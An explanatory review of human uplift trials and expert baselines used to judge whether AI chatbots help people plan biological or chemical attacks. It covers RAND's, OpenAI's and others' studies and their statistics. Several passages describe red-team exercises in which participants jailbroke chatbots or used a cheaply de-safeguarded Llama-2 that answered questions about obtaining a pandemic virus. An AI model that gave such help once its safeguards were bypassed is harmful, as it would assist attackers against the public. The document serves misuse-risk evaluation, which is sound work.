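# Human uplift trials and expert baselines for AI misuse risk, 2024 to 2026

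## What an uplift trial measures and how many people it needs

A human uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers set two groups the same task, give only one group the system, and compare the results. In AI safety, the task usually stands in for part of a serious crime, most often one involving a biological weapon, and the aim is to learn whether a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude would really help someone commit it. Companies, government institutes and academic groups have run such trials since 2023, and companies cite the results when they decide how to release a new model.

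Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance compared with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. The definition needs an alternative because much hazardous information is already in textbooks and on websites, and a model that repeats it to someone who could have looked it up adds very little.

Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several other meanings. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI, harmful or not. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has kept the term for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another, which involves no people. The guidelines avoid the word because it presupposes an improvement, when AI can also leave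 performance unchanged or make it worse. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call it a misnomer for the same reason, but keep it because it is the established term in policy discussion. The objection is fair, since a trial can find an uplift of zero or less.

Uplift matters in practice because AI developers have tied release decisions to it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon published their own frameworks linking a model's release to risk thresholds. The companies' wording is mostly comparative, whereas a threshold based on knowledge alone would also cover a good encyclopaedia. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes versions in which OpenAI undertakes to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological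 threats, and Anthropic undertakes to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each company has decided for itself how much help is meaningful, using its own tasks and criteria.

Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights define "material uplift" in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The gain must be unlikely to be due to chance, amount to at least 10% of the scoring scale's range, and appear both when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to revise a plan they already have. The 10% threshold is a judgement call, but it is explicit, so readers can challenge it.

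### Why a model's score is not enough

Testing a model alone is much cheaper than testing people. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a computer can run on every new model within hours. A high score on virology questions does not by itself show that anyone with the model can get the help a virologist would give.

A model's benchmark score is an unreliable guide to how much the model would help a novice. A novice has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and then carry out the task, perhaps with their hands. Many people use the tools badly. Practitioners whom McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, often saw participants use the AI less than the researchers had expected. Some participants may not realise, for example, that they can upload a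 photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Benchmarks also don't test people working without the model, so they cannot measure what the same novice would have managed with a search engine. A benchmark score can also understate the risk, since a person who checks the model's answers against other sources may do better than the model does alone.

In Amazon's study, the model gave material uplift in the radiological field but not in the chemical one, by the test of Gupta and colleagues. The expert graders' ratings alone would not have predicted this difference, because they rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 68% of the radiological cases and 69% of the chemical ones. Only about 45 people worked on chemical plans with the model from the start, so the study could have missed a moderate effect there.

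Researchers therefore use three comparisons. In the cheapest, they give a model and a group of experts the same questions. The experts' score is the expert baseline. Beating it shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that people can use that knowledge.

The comparison that best matches most safety policies is between novices with the AI and novices without it. A novice is someone with little or no training in the task, though the exact cutoff varies by study.

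Researchers can also compare experts who have the AI with experts who don't. Gupta and colleagues deliberately exclude experts, arguing that they could already plan an attack and that the policies are about people whom a model would newly enable. That is a good reason if the threshold concerns novices, but it does not address the worry that a trained biologist with a strong model might achieve something no biologist can today. Some developers have run trials with PhD scientists.

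Vaccaro and colleagues would have every human trial also test the model working alone. If a novice with the AI scores the same as the AI alone, the novice has probably just passed on its answers.

### The parts of a trial

Researchers design a trial around a specific threat. They choose the type of attacker, the harm the attacker intends and the stage of the work that an AI might make easier. A trial about a lone amateur planning an attack has little in common, beyond the method, with a trial about a skilled group working in a laboratory, so neither result can be used in place of the other.

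Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which of a terrorist's traits matter and find participants who share them. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in biology. They reasoned that people with less training could not act on the model's advice and people with more would not need it. Recruiting under these criteria is slow. The team invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and ended with 527 participants across the four weapon types. Organisations short of time sometimes use their own staff, or only people with a security clearance, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that both groups may know more than the attackers they represent.

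Researchers then decide at random who gets the AI. People who choose to use AI tools differ in skill and enthusiasm from people who do not, so simply comparing the two groups would mix those differences with the effect of the tool. Random assignment evens out the differences on average, including ones nobody thought to measure. In a small trial, one arm (one of the groups being compared) can still end up with abler people by luck. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends measuring expertise and experience with AI beforehand, and randomising within bands of similar people.

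The control condition is what the other arm gets instead of the AI model, and it is hard to keep free of AI. "The internet alone" used to mean a search engine and web pages, but search engines now give AI-written answers, and chatbots have written some of the pages. Some developers specify the online resources of 2023, which gives a cleaner contrast with a world before capable chatbots but is less representative of what an attacker could use today. Participants in the control arm can also use a free chatbot at home, and a bonus for success gives them a reason to. Doing so reduces the measured uplift. Researchers can hand out monitored laptops, which help detect this but don't fully prevent it.

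The AI arm's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. If the model refuses half the questions, the trial measures the safeguards. A company that wants to know the worst case may therefore supply a version without safeguards and train participants to prompt it. Getting the best performance out of a model in this way is called elicitation. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants in worst-case trials should have such training or prior experience. But if only the AI arm is trained, the training may also teach that arm some biology, so it is safer to train both arms.

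No ethics board would let participants build a weapon, so the task is a harmless proxy. In a computer-based trial, people answer questions or write a plan. In a wet-lab trial, they handle living cells, DNA or chemicals, with a benign organism or substance in place of the dangerous one. Plans are much cheaper to collect, and they leave participants free to choose their own approach, but many of the same practitioners found tasks on paper "highly dubious" as a proxy for the real task. A trial can also either follow an entire project with few instructions or test a single skill in detail, and few budgets cover both.

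Scoring is simple when an experiment either worked or did not. Written plans need graders, whose opinions about AI could affect their scores, so the graders should not know which arm produced which plan. Gupta and colleagues had staff remove giveaways such as "the LLM told me" before four to six experts scored each plan. When two experts differed by three points or more on an 11-point scale, the team brought in another expert. A "likelihood of success" score for a plan that nobody carried out is still an expert's guess.

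The primary endpoint is the one outcome, fixed in advance, that the team will use to answer the trial's main question. A team that measures 12 outcomes in four subgroups has 48 comparisons. If the AI has no effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test is above 90%. Naming the endpoint beforehand, ideally in a public register, stops the team from choosing its main question after seeing the results.

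Researchers classify these problems by the kind of validity they threaten, and Paskov and colleagues use three kinds. Construct validity is the degree to which a trial measures what it is supposed to measure. A plan that impresses a grader, for example, may be poor evidence that its writer could grow a virus. Internal validity is the degree to which the AI alone explains the difference between the arms. A trial loses it when people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot. External validity is the degree to which the result carries over to other people, settings and models. Students paid by the hour for one week may be a poor guide to what a fanatic could do in a year.

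### Ratios, differences and the number of people

If 1 in 100 novices succeeds at a task with the internet alone, and 4 in 100 succeed with an AI system while the other 96 fail, the effect can be reported in two ways. The absolute difference is the success rate in the AI arm minus the rate in the control arm, here 3 percentage points. The risk ratio is the AI arm's rate divided by the control arm's, here 4, which means the AI system quadrupled the chance of success. A ratio of 1 would mean it had no effect.

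Both descriptions are correct, and a reader needs both. A 3-point increase means the AI would add about 30 successes if 1,000 people attempted the task outside the trial, but only 0.3 on average if ten did. Whether 3 points is a small difference also depends on how much harm a success could do, and it is large if one success could kill thousands of people.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio as the main measure because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks. It works tolerably for success rates but not for graders' marks, because the zero on a marking scale is arbitrary. If assistance raises a plan's mark from 2 to 4 on a scale that starts at 0, the ratio is 2. If the same scale starts at 1, the marks become 3 and 5, and the ratio is about 1.7.

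When nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked. That is right in principle, but in a small trial an infinite ratio can also arise by chance. If unaided novices succeed 5% of the time, there is still a 36% chance that none of 20 will.

How many people, then, does a trial need? The answer depends on its statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a comparison of two success rates the standard approximation is

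n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of people in each arm, p₁ the success rate without the AI and p₂ the rate with it. The two z values come from the normal distribution and express how careful the researchers want to be. A one-sided 5% test looks only for an improvement and accepts a 5% risk of announcing one when the AI does nothing, which makes z_α 1.645. Power of 90% makes z_β 1.282. The square of their sum is about 8.56.

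Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% requires about 214 people per arm. The square bracket is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.25, the squared difference is 0.01, and 8.56 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 214. A rise from 2% to 4% is also a doubling, but detecting it requires about 1,240 people per arm. The bracket falls to 0.058, but the squared difference falls proportionally much more, to 0.0004.

With 214 people per arm, the researchers would expect about 21 successes in one arm and 43 in the other. With 1,240 per arm, they would expect about 25 and 50. Telling a doubling from luck takes roughly that many successes whatever the task, so a trial needs more people when successes are rare. Misuse trials tend to have this problem because almost every novice fails at the tasks that matter most.

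Actual trials are much smaller. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with practitioners, and the median sample across all topics was 110 people. A trial of that size, split into two arms of 55, has a little over a 40% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 20%. For the rise from 2% to 4%, it would produce on average one success in the control arm and two in the AI arm, too few to support any conclusion. A 2025 laboratory trial enrolled 153 novices, also far fewer than the 428 needed to detect even the rise from 10% to 20%.

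*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes a more modest goal for descriptive studies, which is to observe at least one rare success. If about 1% of attempts with the AI succeed, the paper suggests starting with at least 100 people in the AI arm. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one success is 63%, and raising it to 95% takes 299 people. One success in the AI arm would not show that the AI caused it.

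Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or missed dangers are the worse mistake. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims that AI has an effect, because false alarms in a young field set bad precedents. With a one-sided test and 90% power, that raises the sample sizes in the two examples to 372 and about 2,160 people per arm. For misuse, Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They want at least 95% power at the usual 5% threshold, which requires 271 and about 1,570 people per arm in the same examples. They also warn against strict corrections for multiple comparisons, which Gupta and colleagues apply. Vaccaro and colleagues' approach seems better for deciding whether to release a model, because a stricter standard of proof reduces false discoveries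 but also makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass a safety test.

Researchers call a result statistically significant when a difference at least that large would be improbable if the AI had no effect. A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but often also with a large one. If a trial had 100 people per arm, with 2 successes in the control arm and 4 in the AI arm, the difference would be nowhere near significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, would run from about 0.4 to about 11. Reporting only "no significant uplift" would be accurate but useless, because the AI may have cut the success rate by more than half or multiplied it by ten.

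A company that wants to claim safety needs an equivalence test, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for null results. The researchers first state the smallest effect that would worry them, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large or larger. The imaginary trial could not rule out even a fivefold improvement, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give of a worrying effect.

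## 2023 to early 2024: red-team exercises and the first controlled studies

The first researchers to test whether chatbots could help with a biological attack used red teaming, a method from computer security in which people play the attacker to find out what a system lets them do. They had no control group. A red-team exercise can show that a model gives out dangerous information, but it can't show uplift because it doesn't measure what the same people could do without the model.

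### Exercises without a control group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students and instructors with no scientific training formed three groups of three or four and spent an hour asking GPT-4, Bard and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how a person might obtain them. Two groups used tricks they had found online to get around occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

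The exercise showed that the safeguards of mid-2023 were easy to get past, but it provides little evidence about uplift. Participants could use search engines throughout, and there was no comparison group using search alone. They had also heard experts lecture on biological risk, so they had some idea of what to ask. The only data were the groups' own accounts at the end of the hour. Soice and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was qualitative and not a rigorous experiment, and they noticed that the chatbots' answers left out a major obstacle to making one of the viruses. They still conclude in their abstract that language models will make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identify them, which an hour of questions and answers cannot support.

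Two of the same researchers worked on a second exercise, published that October. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone could download. One version was Meta's original. Other developers had retrained the second to ignore its safeguards, and the team trained it further on virology papers, which made no noticeable difference. For one to three hours, participants asked both versions openly malicious questions and tried to work out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The original almost always refused, while the altered version almost always tried to answer. No participant gathered everything needed, though one came very close.

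This exercise compared two versions of one model, so it measured the effect of the safeguards. Removing them cost about $200, while training the model had cost Meta millions. The firmest result is therefore that safeguards on a downloadable model don't last. The researchers also checked the chat logs against a list of the information an attacker would need. Whenever participants had missed an important item, the researchers asked the altered model about it, and each time it produced the answer. The researchers could get through a complete route in under an hour, but they already knew what a correct answer looked like, while the participants lost considerable time to invented citations and facts.

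Gopal and colleagues respond to the objection that all of this is already on the internet by arguing that a chatbot makes it easier to use, because it saves people from reading dozens of pages and lets them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. This claim about uplift is plausible, but the study had no internet-only arm to test it. One commenter on the forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* agreed that good science needs a control group but still thought a study without one was reason enough for temporary regulation.

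For *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic used leading biosecurity experts instead of students. They spent more than 150 hours over six months questioning a model without the monitoring that covers the public product. The model sometimes gave detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most areas. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor and make some otherwise impossible tasks possible, and it called both effects "likely small today" but growing relatively fast. It published no scores and reported no comparison group working without the model, so "small" was a judgement rather than a measurement. The company recognised this gap and wanted researchers to measure repeatedly how much a model speeds people up compared with a search engine.

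### RAND's 12 teams

RAND was already working on a comparison between language models and the internet. An interim report (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023) found that language models could produce worrying text, but left the practical effect to later research. The final results appeared in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The study randomly gave some teams a language model and left others with the internet alone.

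Twelve teams of three people played the attackers in four scenarios, involving a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that RAND calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Both models dated from summer 2023, and RAND did not disclose their names. The suggested mix for a team was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models, so the participants were not novices, but few needed to know much about bioterrorism. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan of attack. Every team also received two pages of advice on using a chatbot, including how to jailbreak it by wording a request so that it answers something it would normally refuse.

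Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged whether the biology was feasible, and the security experts judged the operation. The judges gave provisional scores, then met for two days. For each plan, those with the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons before everyone submitted a final score. RAND combined the biology and operation scores into a viability score using the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which penalizes plans that are strong in one area and weak in the other. For example, a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, below the ordinary average of 3.

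| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with a model did slightly worse on biology and slightly better on operations, but neither difference was significant. No plan came close to the 7 points rated satisfactory on the scale.

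Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is the smallest observed difference that would have been significant, and the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. Judging by the spread of the scores in the table, an 80% chance would require a true effect of about 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to +0.8, so the models could have made plans noticeably worse or better. They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times the sample, but at 80% power it would take more like 33 times, or about 400 teams.

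Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams with model access but different backgrounds to the third scenario. Two had operational experience and little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was good at jailbreaking but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Judging from its chat logs and interviews, it owed this to diligent reading of scientific papers and not to the model. Only four judges scored its plan, however, and they did so without the two-day meeting that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even allowing for that, scores within a single scenario differed by more than three points. With only four teams in the control arm, one unusual team can also shift the comparison. For example, the internet-only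 team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it got the lowest score in that arm.

LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and most teams using it fell back on ordinary searching. One team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B answered more readily, but getting past its safeguards took time, and its useful answers came in small pieces that people had to check. One team using LLM B thought the model might be "a net neutral" once they accounted for the checking.

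The study tested two public products with their safeguards on, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a model without safeguards. Their first key finding is nevertheless that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" the models' "capability frontier as assistive tools". A study with twelve teams and two models that hindered their users can't establish that. RAND is more careful in the accompanying summary, where it says that the models "did not measurably change the risk".

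### OpenAI's 100 participants

At the end of the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) presented a larger trial with 50 experts, who had PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4, which made four arms of 25 people.

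To avoid refusals, OpenAI gave the experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. They used it in a guarded facility where staff took away their phones and a proctor watched their screens. The students used the standard model. The two groups' gains can't be compared cleanly, because the groups differed in both training and model. OpenAI also warns that the students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

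Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one task for each of the study's five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task involved a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a real plan. As a result, participants didn't try to plan a whole attack, as RAND's teams had. They had up to five hours and typically needed about three. Those in the AI arms received training in using the model, but they didn't have to use it, and a few never did.

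An expert from Gryphon with a PhD in virology graded the answers without knowing which arm they came from, and a second expert confirmed the grades. They used three scales from 1 to 10. Accuracy measured whether an answer contained the key steps, and participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones that depended on it. Completeness measured whether the answer included the practical details needed to carry out those steps, and innovation measured whether it took a new approach. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

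On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and the gain for students was 0.25 points. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. On magnification and formulation, GPT-4 brought students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty.

The gains in completeness are harder to interpret. Language models write long, detailed answers, while a person working from web pages may find a detail, recognise its importance and still not write it down. Part of the gain could therefore come from a difference in note-taking.

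OpenAI also counted how many people scored 8 or more for accuracy, which it treated as a level of concern. More people with GPT-4 reached that score on almost every task, but again none of the differences was significant.

### The dispute over the correction

Whether the experts' gain counted as significant depended on how many comparisons the study made. OpenAI compared the arms separately for each measure, task and group of participants, using one-sided t-tests, a standard way of comparing two averages. It then applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI counted them all, a result needed a p-value of 0.001 or lower to be significant, and no result met that threshold.

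In a footnote, OpenAI concedes that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had made no correction, "this difference would be statistically significant". OpenAI doesn't specify which group it means, but it is very unlikely to mean the students alone. Their gain of 0.25 points would be significant without the correction only if their average scores had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of about half a point or less, which is implausibly small. The experts' gain would be significant with any standard deviation below about 1.9 points.

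Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objected to the Bonferroni correction in February 2024. He pointed out that experts had done better with GPT-4 on all five tasks and that, on one reading, they were four times as likely to succeed at formulation. He wanted a larger trial with experts and "a single preregistered test with no Bonferroni correction".

There is a good case for his view. The Bonferroni correction is meant for dozens of unrelated tests, but this study's main question was obviously whether the model makes people's answers more accurate. The study's measures also overlap, since accurate answers are often complete too, and the correction is stricter than necessary when measures overlap.

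But OpenAI had not named total accuracy as its primary endpoint, and it could not validly choose one after seeing the results. Marcus's own examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The fourfold gain at formulation is on one task out of five, and with 25 experts per arm, such a ratio can rest on very few people. If five experts succeeded and GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five would be in the GPT-4 arm 17% of the time. If the tasks were independent, the GPT-4 arm would do better on all five by chance 1 time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so an arm that happened to get more capable experts would tend to lead on every one.

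Marcus was right about what the next trial should look like. The data from this one suggest that the unrestricted GPT-4 helped experts, but they provide little evidence about its effect on students. OpenAI reaches nearly the same conclusion in its discussion, stating that the model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats".

The argument over the correction also drew attention away from the size of the effect. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) reported that the results would have been significant without the correction, a broader claim than OpenAI's footnote, which covered only total accuracy. But he also asked whether there was more to consider than significance. OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. Two years later, Gupta and colleagues proposed a threshold of 10% of the scale's range, which would be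 0.9 points here. The experts' gain of 0.88 falls just short, which mostly shows how much a conclusion can depend on an arbitrary threshold.

### What 25 people per arm can detect

For average marks, the counterpart of the sample-size formula for success rates gives the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect:

d = (z_α + z_β) × √(2 ÷ n)

Here d is the difference between the arms, measured in standard deviations, and n is the number of people in each arm. A two-sided 5% test, which can detect harm as well as improvement, has a z_α of 1.96, and 80% power has a z_β of 0.84. These sum to 2.80, so with 25 people per arm, d is 2.80 × 0.283, or about 0.8. An effect of that size would put the average person with the model ahead of 79% of the people without it.

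If scores in OpenAI's trial had a standard deviation of 2 points, the smallest reliably detectable gain would be 1.6 points, almost twice the 0.88 points observed among experts. A trial of this size would detect a true gain of 0.88 points only about a third of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take a little over 80 people per arm. With the significance threshold lowered to 0.001 to correct for multiple comparisons, the smallest reliably detectable gain rises to about 1.1 standard deviations, or 2.2 points, even with a one-sided test, and the chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points drops to about 5%.

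OpenAI knew that the trial's sample was too small to detect anything but very large effects. Money and time limited its size, and so did the fact that every participant in such a study learns something about making biological weapons. The company wanted to be able to repeat the test for new models and expected other developers to run their own, so it reasonably tried to expose as few people as possible each time.

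The choice of rule is harder to defend. OpenAI describes the study as groundwork for a "tripwire", a test that warns of danger early. Both OpenAI and Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. Yet OpenAI chose a correction that makes missed dangers more likely. A small trial meant as a tripwire should have had one main outcome and a lenient threshold.

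### Refusals, paper plans and false reassurance

Refusals make it hard to tell what a trial has measured. In OpenAI's data, a simple text search found a refusal in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A second count, which used GPT-4 to look for refusals and technical errors, found 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts. The students also spent a fair amount of time trying to work around the safeguards, so they may have gained less than the experts partly because they got fewer answers. RAND's results have the same weakness, since a team that gives up on a refusing model and switches to a search engine is working under nearly the same conditions as the control group.

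Studies can legitimately test how much a public product helps an attacker with its safeguards on, but the results apply only while those safeguards work. The $200 version of Llama-2 suggests that a downloadable model's safeguards may not last long.

The other weakness of these trials is that they were written tests in which nobody made anything. Mouton and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng's observation that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. The historical record suggests the same. In a database they cite, only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. OpenAI was surprised by how easily people could find step-by-step methods online without any AI, and it reasoned that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise is more likely to stop attackers. If that's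 right, a written test measures help with what was already the easiest part of the work.

The RAND and OpenAI trials could have overstated or understated how much a model helps. A written plan can improve and still be useless. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in March 2025, even the best plan written with a model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. But a model might be most useful when an experiment has gone wrong and someone at the bench doesn't know why, and neither RAND's trial nor OpenAI's could have detected that kind of help.

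News coverage mostly treated the lack of a significant result as good news. The education company DeepLearning.AI titled its summary *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and wrote of "negligible additional risk". Gizmodo's partly joking headline, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon*, gave the same impression. Anders (2024) kept closer to OpenAI's wording in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*.

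Part of the problem was OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", because "at most" describes the largest effect the data allow. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' gain in accuracy would run from about −0.3 to 2.0 points, and a gain of 2 points on a 10-point scale is not mild. OpenAI would have needed an equivalence test to justify "at most", and it reported none. Mouton and colleagues were confident about the capability frontier, but they were more careful at the end of their report, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

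## 2024 to 2026: expert baselines and how models passed them

The studies of 2023 and early 2024 did not give AI companies a quick way to judge a new model. A benchmark is quick to run, and once specialists have answered its questions, researchers can compare every later model's score to theirs with almost no extra work.

The specialists' score gave developers a way to rule a model safe. A novice trying to make a biological weapon would get stuck at practical steps where only an experienced scientist could help. If a model does worse than such scientists on questions about those steps, even with the best prompting, it can't take their place, and its developer can skip the human uplift trial. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan along these lines, which starts with public biology benchmarks, then compares the model with experts on questions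 about biological weapons, and ends with more ambitious uplift trials in a wet lab.

The argument is incomplete because a model can know less than an expert and still teach a novice a lot. Comparing models with experts was only a rough test, and how strict it was depended on how high the experts scored.

### Building a baseline

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that can run software and search the web on their own. Test-takers solve its three tasks, Fragment Design, Screening Evasion and Liquid Handling Robot, mainly by writing code. For the expert baseline, the team recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning work and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. Each task's baseline uses results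 from 9 to 13 people.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of an expert. Requiring Python experience probably raised the scores on these tasks, but it also excluded good laboratory biologists who don't program. Specialisation matters just as much, because a virologist may know one family of viruses well and have little experience with the rest. An average over questions from the whole field will therefore be lower than an average over questions from each person's own area.

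Time limits also lower expert scores. Five hours is generous for a test, but a scientist with a real problem can spend weeks on it. Internet access raises scores and makes the comparison more relevant, since an attacker also has a search engine. Without it, the test would partly measure memory, where language models have an obvious advantage. Experts who secretly used a chatbot would raise the baseline, so Liu and colleagues took screenshots of the experts' screens through the freelancing platform Upwork and compared the experts' submissions with AI-written answers.

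Pay came to $40 an hour for participants who used the full five hours, on condition of "reasonable effort", which gave them little reason to double-check their work. Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback on their performance would have raised participants' later scores, because some would have spent less time on research and more on checking.

The number of experts per question can matter more than any of this, depending on how researchers combine their answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) introduced a test of 99 questions about analysing biological data. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, up to five experts tried each question, and Anthropic called the 76 questions that at least one expert answered correctly "human-solvable".

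Counting a question as solved when at least one of five experts answers it correctly sets a much higher baseline than the average expert's score. If experts answer 22% of questions correctly and their successes are independent, at least one in a panel of five will be right about 71% of the time. The panel solved 76 of the 99 questions (77%). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 82.6% of those 76 and 29.6% of the other 23, or about 70% overall. The model therefore scored below the panel, although someone relying on five experts wouldn't always know which of them was right.

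Anthropic nevertheless reports that Claude matches human experts on the solvable questions. Both descriptions fit the same data, so a claim about "expert level" means little unless the reader knows who the experts were, what conditions they worked under, and how the researchers combined their scores.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known expert baseline comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. The test has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. About three dozen virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of them.

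The experts averaged only 22% on questions in their own fields largely because of the scoring, and they know much more than that figure suggests. Each question lists several statements about an experiment, and test-takers must pick out every correct one, with no credit for a partly right answer. If a question has five statements and each judgement is independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Random guessing would give 3%.

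The choice of questions also lowers the experts' score. People who write difficult benchmarks look for problems that a quick search won't solve, since easy questions soon stop separating one model from another. Some of the official answers may also be wrong or debatable, given that specialists disagree with the answer key on nearly four questions out of five. A virologist whose experiment has failed would normally look at the cells, repeat a step or ask a colleague, none of which is possible on a written test.

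A model that "beats experts" on this test answers difficult written questions better than virologists working alone at a computer, but that doesn't make it a better virologist. The result is still impressive, and it is relevant to misuse because a novice might well describe a failed experiment to a chatbot in writing.

Scores on different tests aren't comparable either. ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 set of biology research tasks called LAB-Bench, tests the ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The expert baseline is 54% on the short-answer version that OpenAI uses. A model that scored 50% on both tests would be slightly below experts on ProtocolQA but would score more than twice as high as experts on the virology test.

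A low baseline was the cautious choice for ruling models safe. Models pass it early, so the developer has to look more closely while they are still fairly weak. With a baseline taken from the best of five experts, the developer would have ruled more capable models safe. But a low baseline becomes a problem when people cite passing it as proof that a model has overtaken scientists.

By late 2026 the gap between models and experts was large. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind both the virology test and ABC-Bench, tested an early variant of a model that OpenAI released that November. The variant lacked the filters that block dangerous biology answers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives its score as about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. With five statements per question, this corresponds to judging about 91% of statements correctly, compared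 with 74% for the experts. The model scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than earlier models on two of SecureBio's other knowledge tests.

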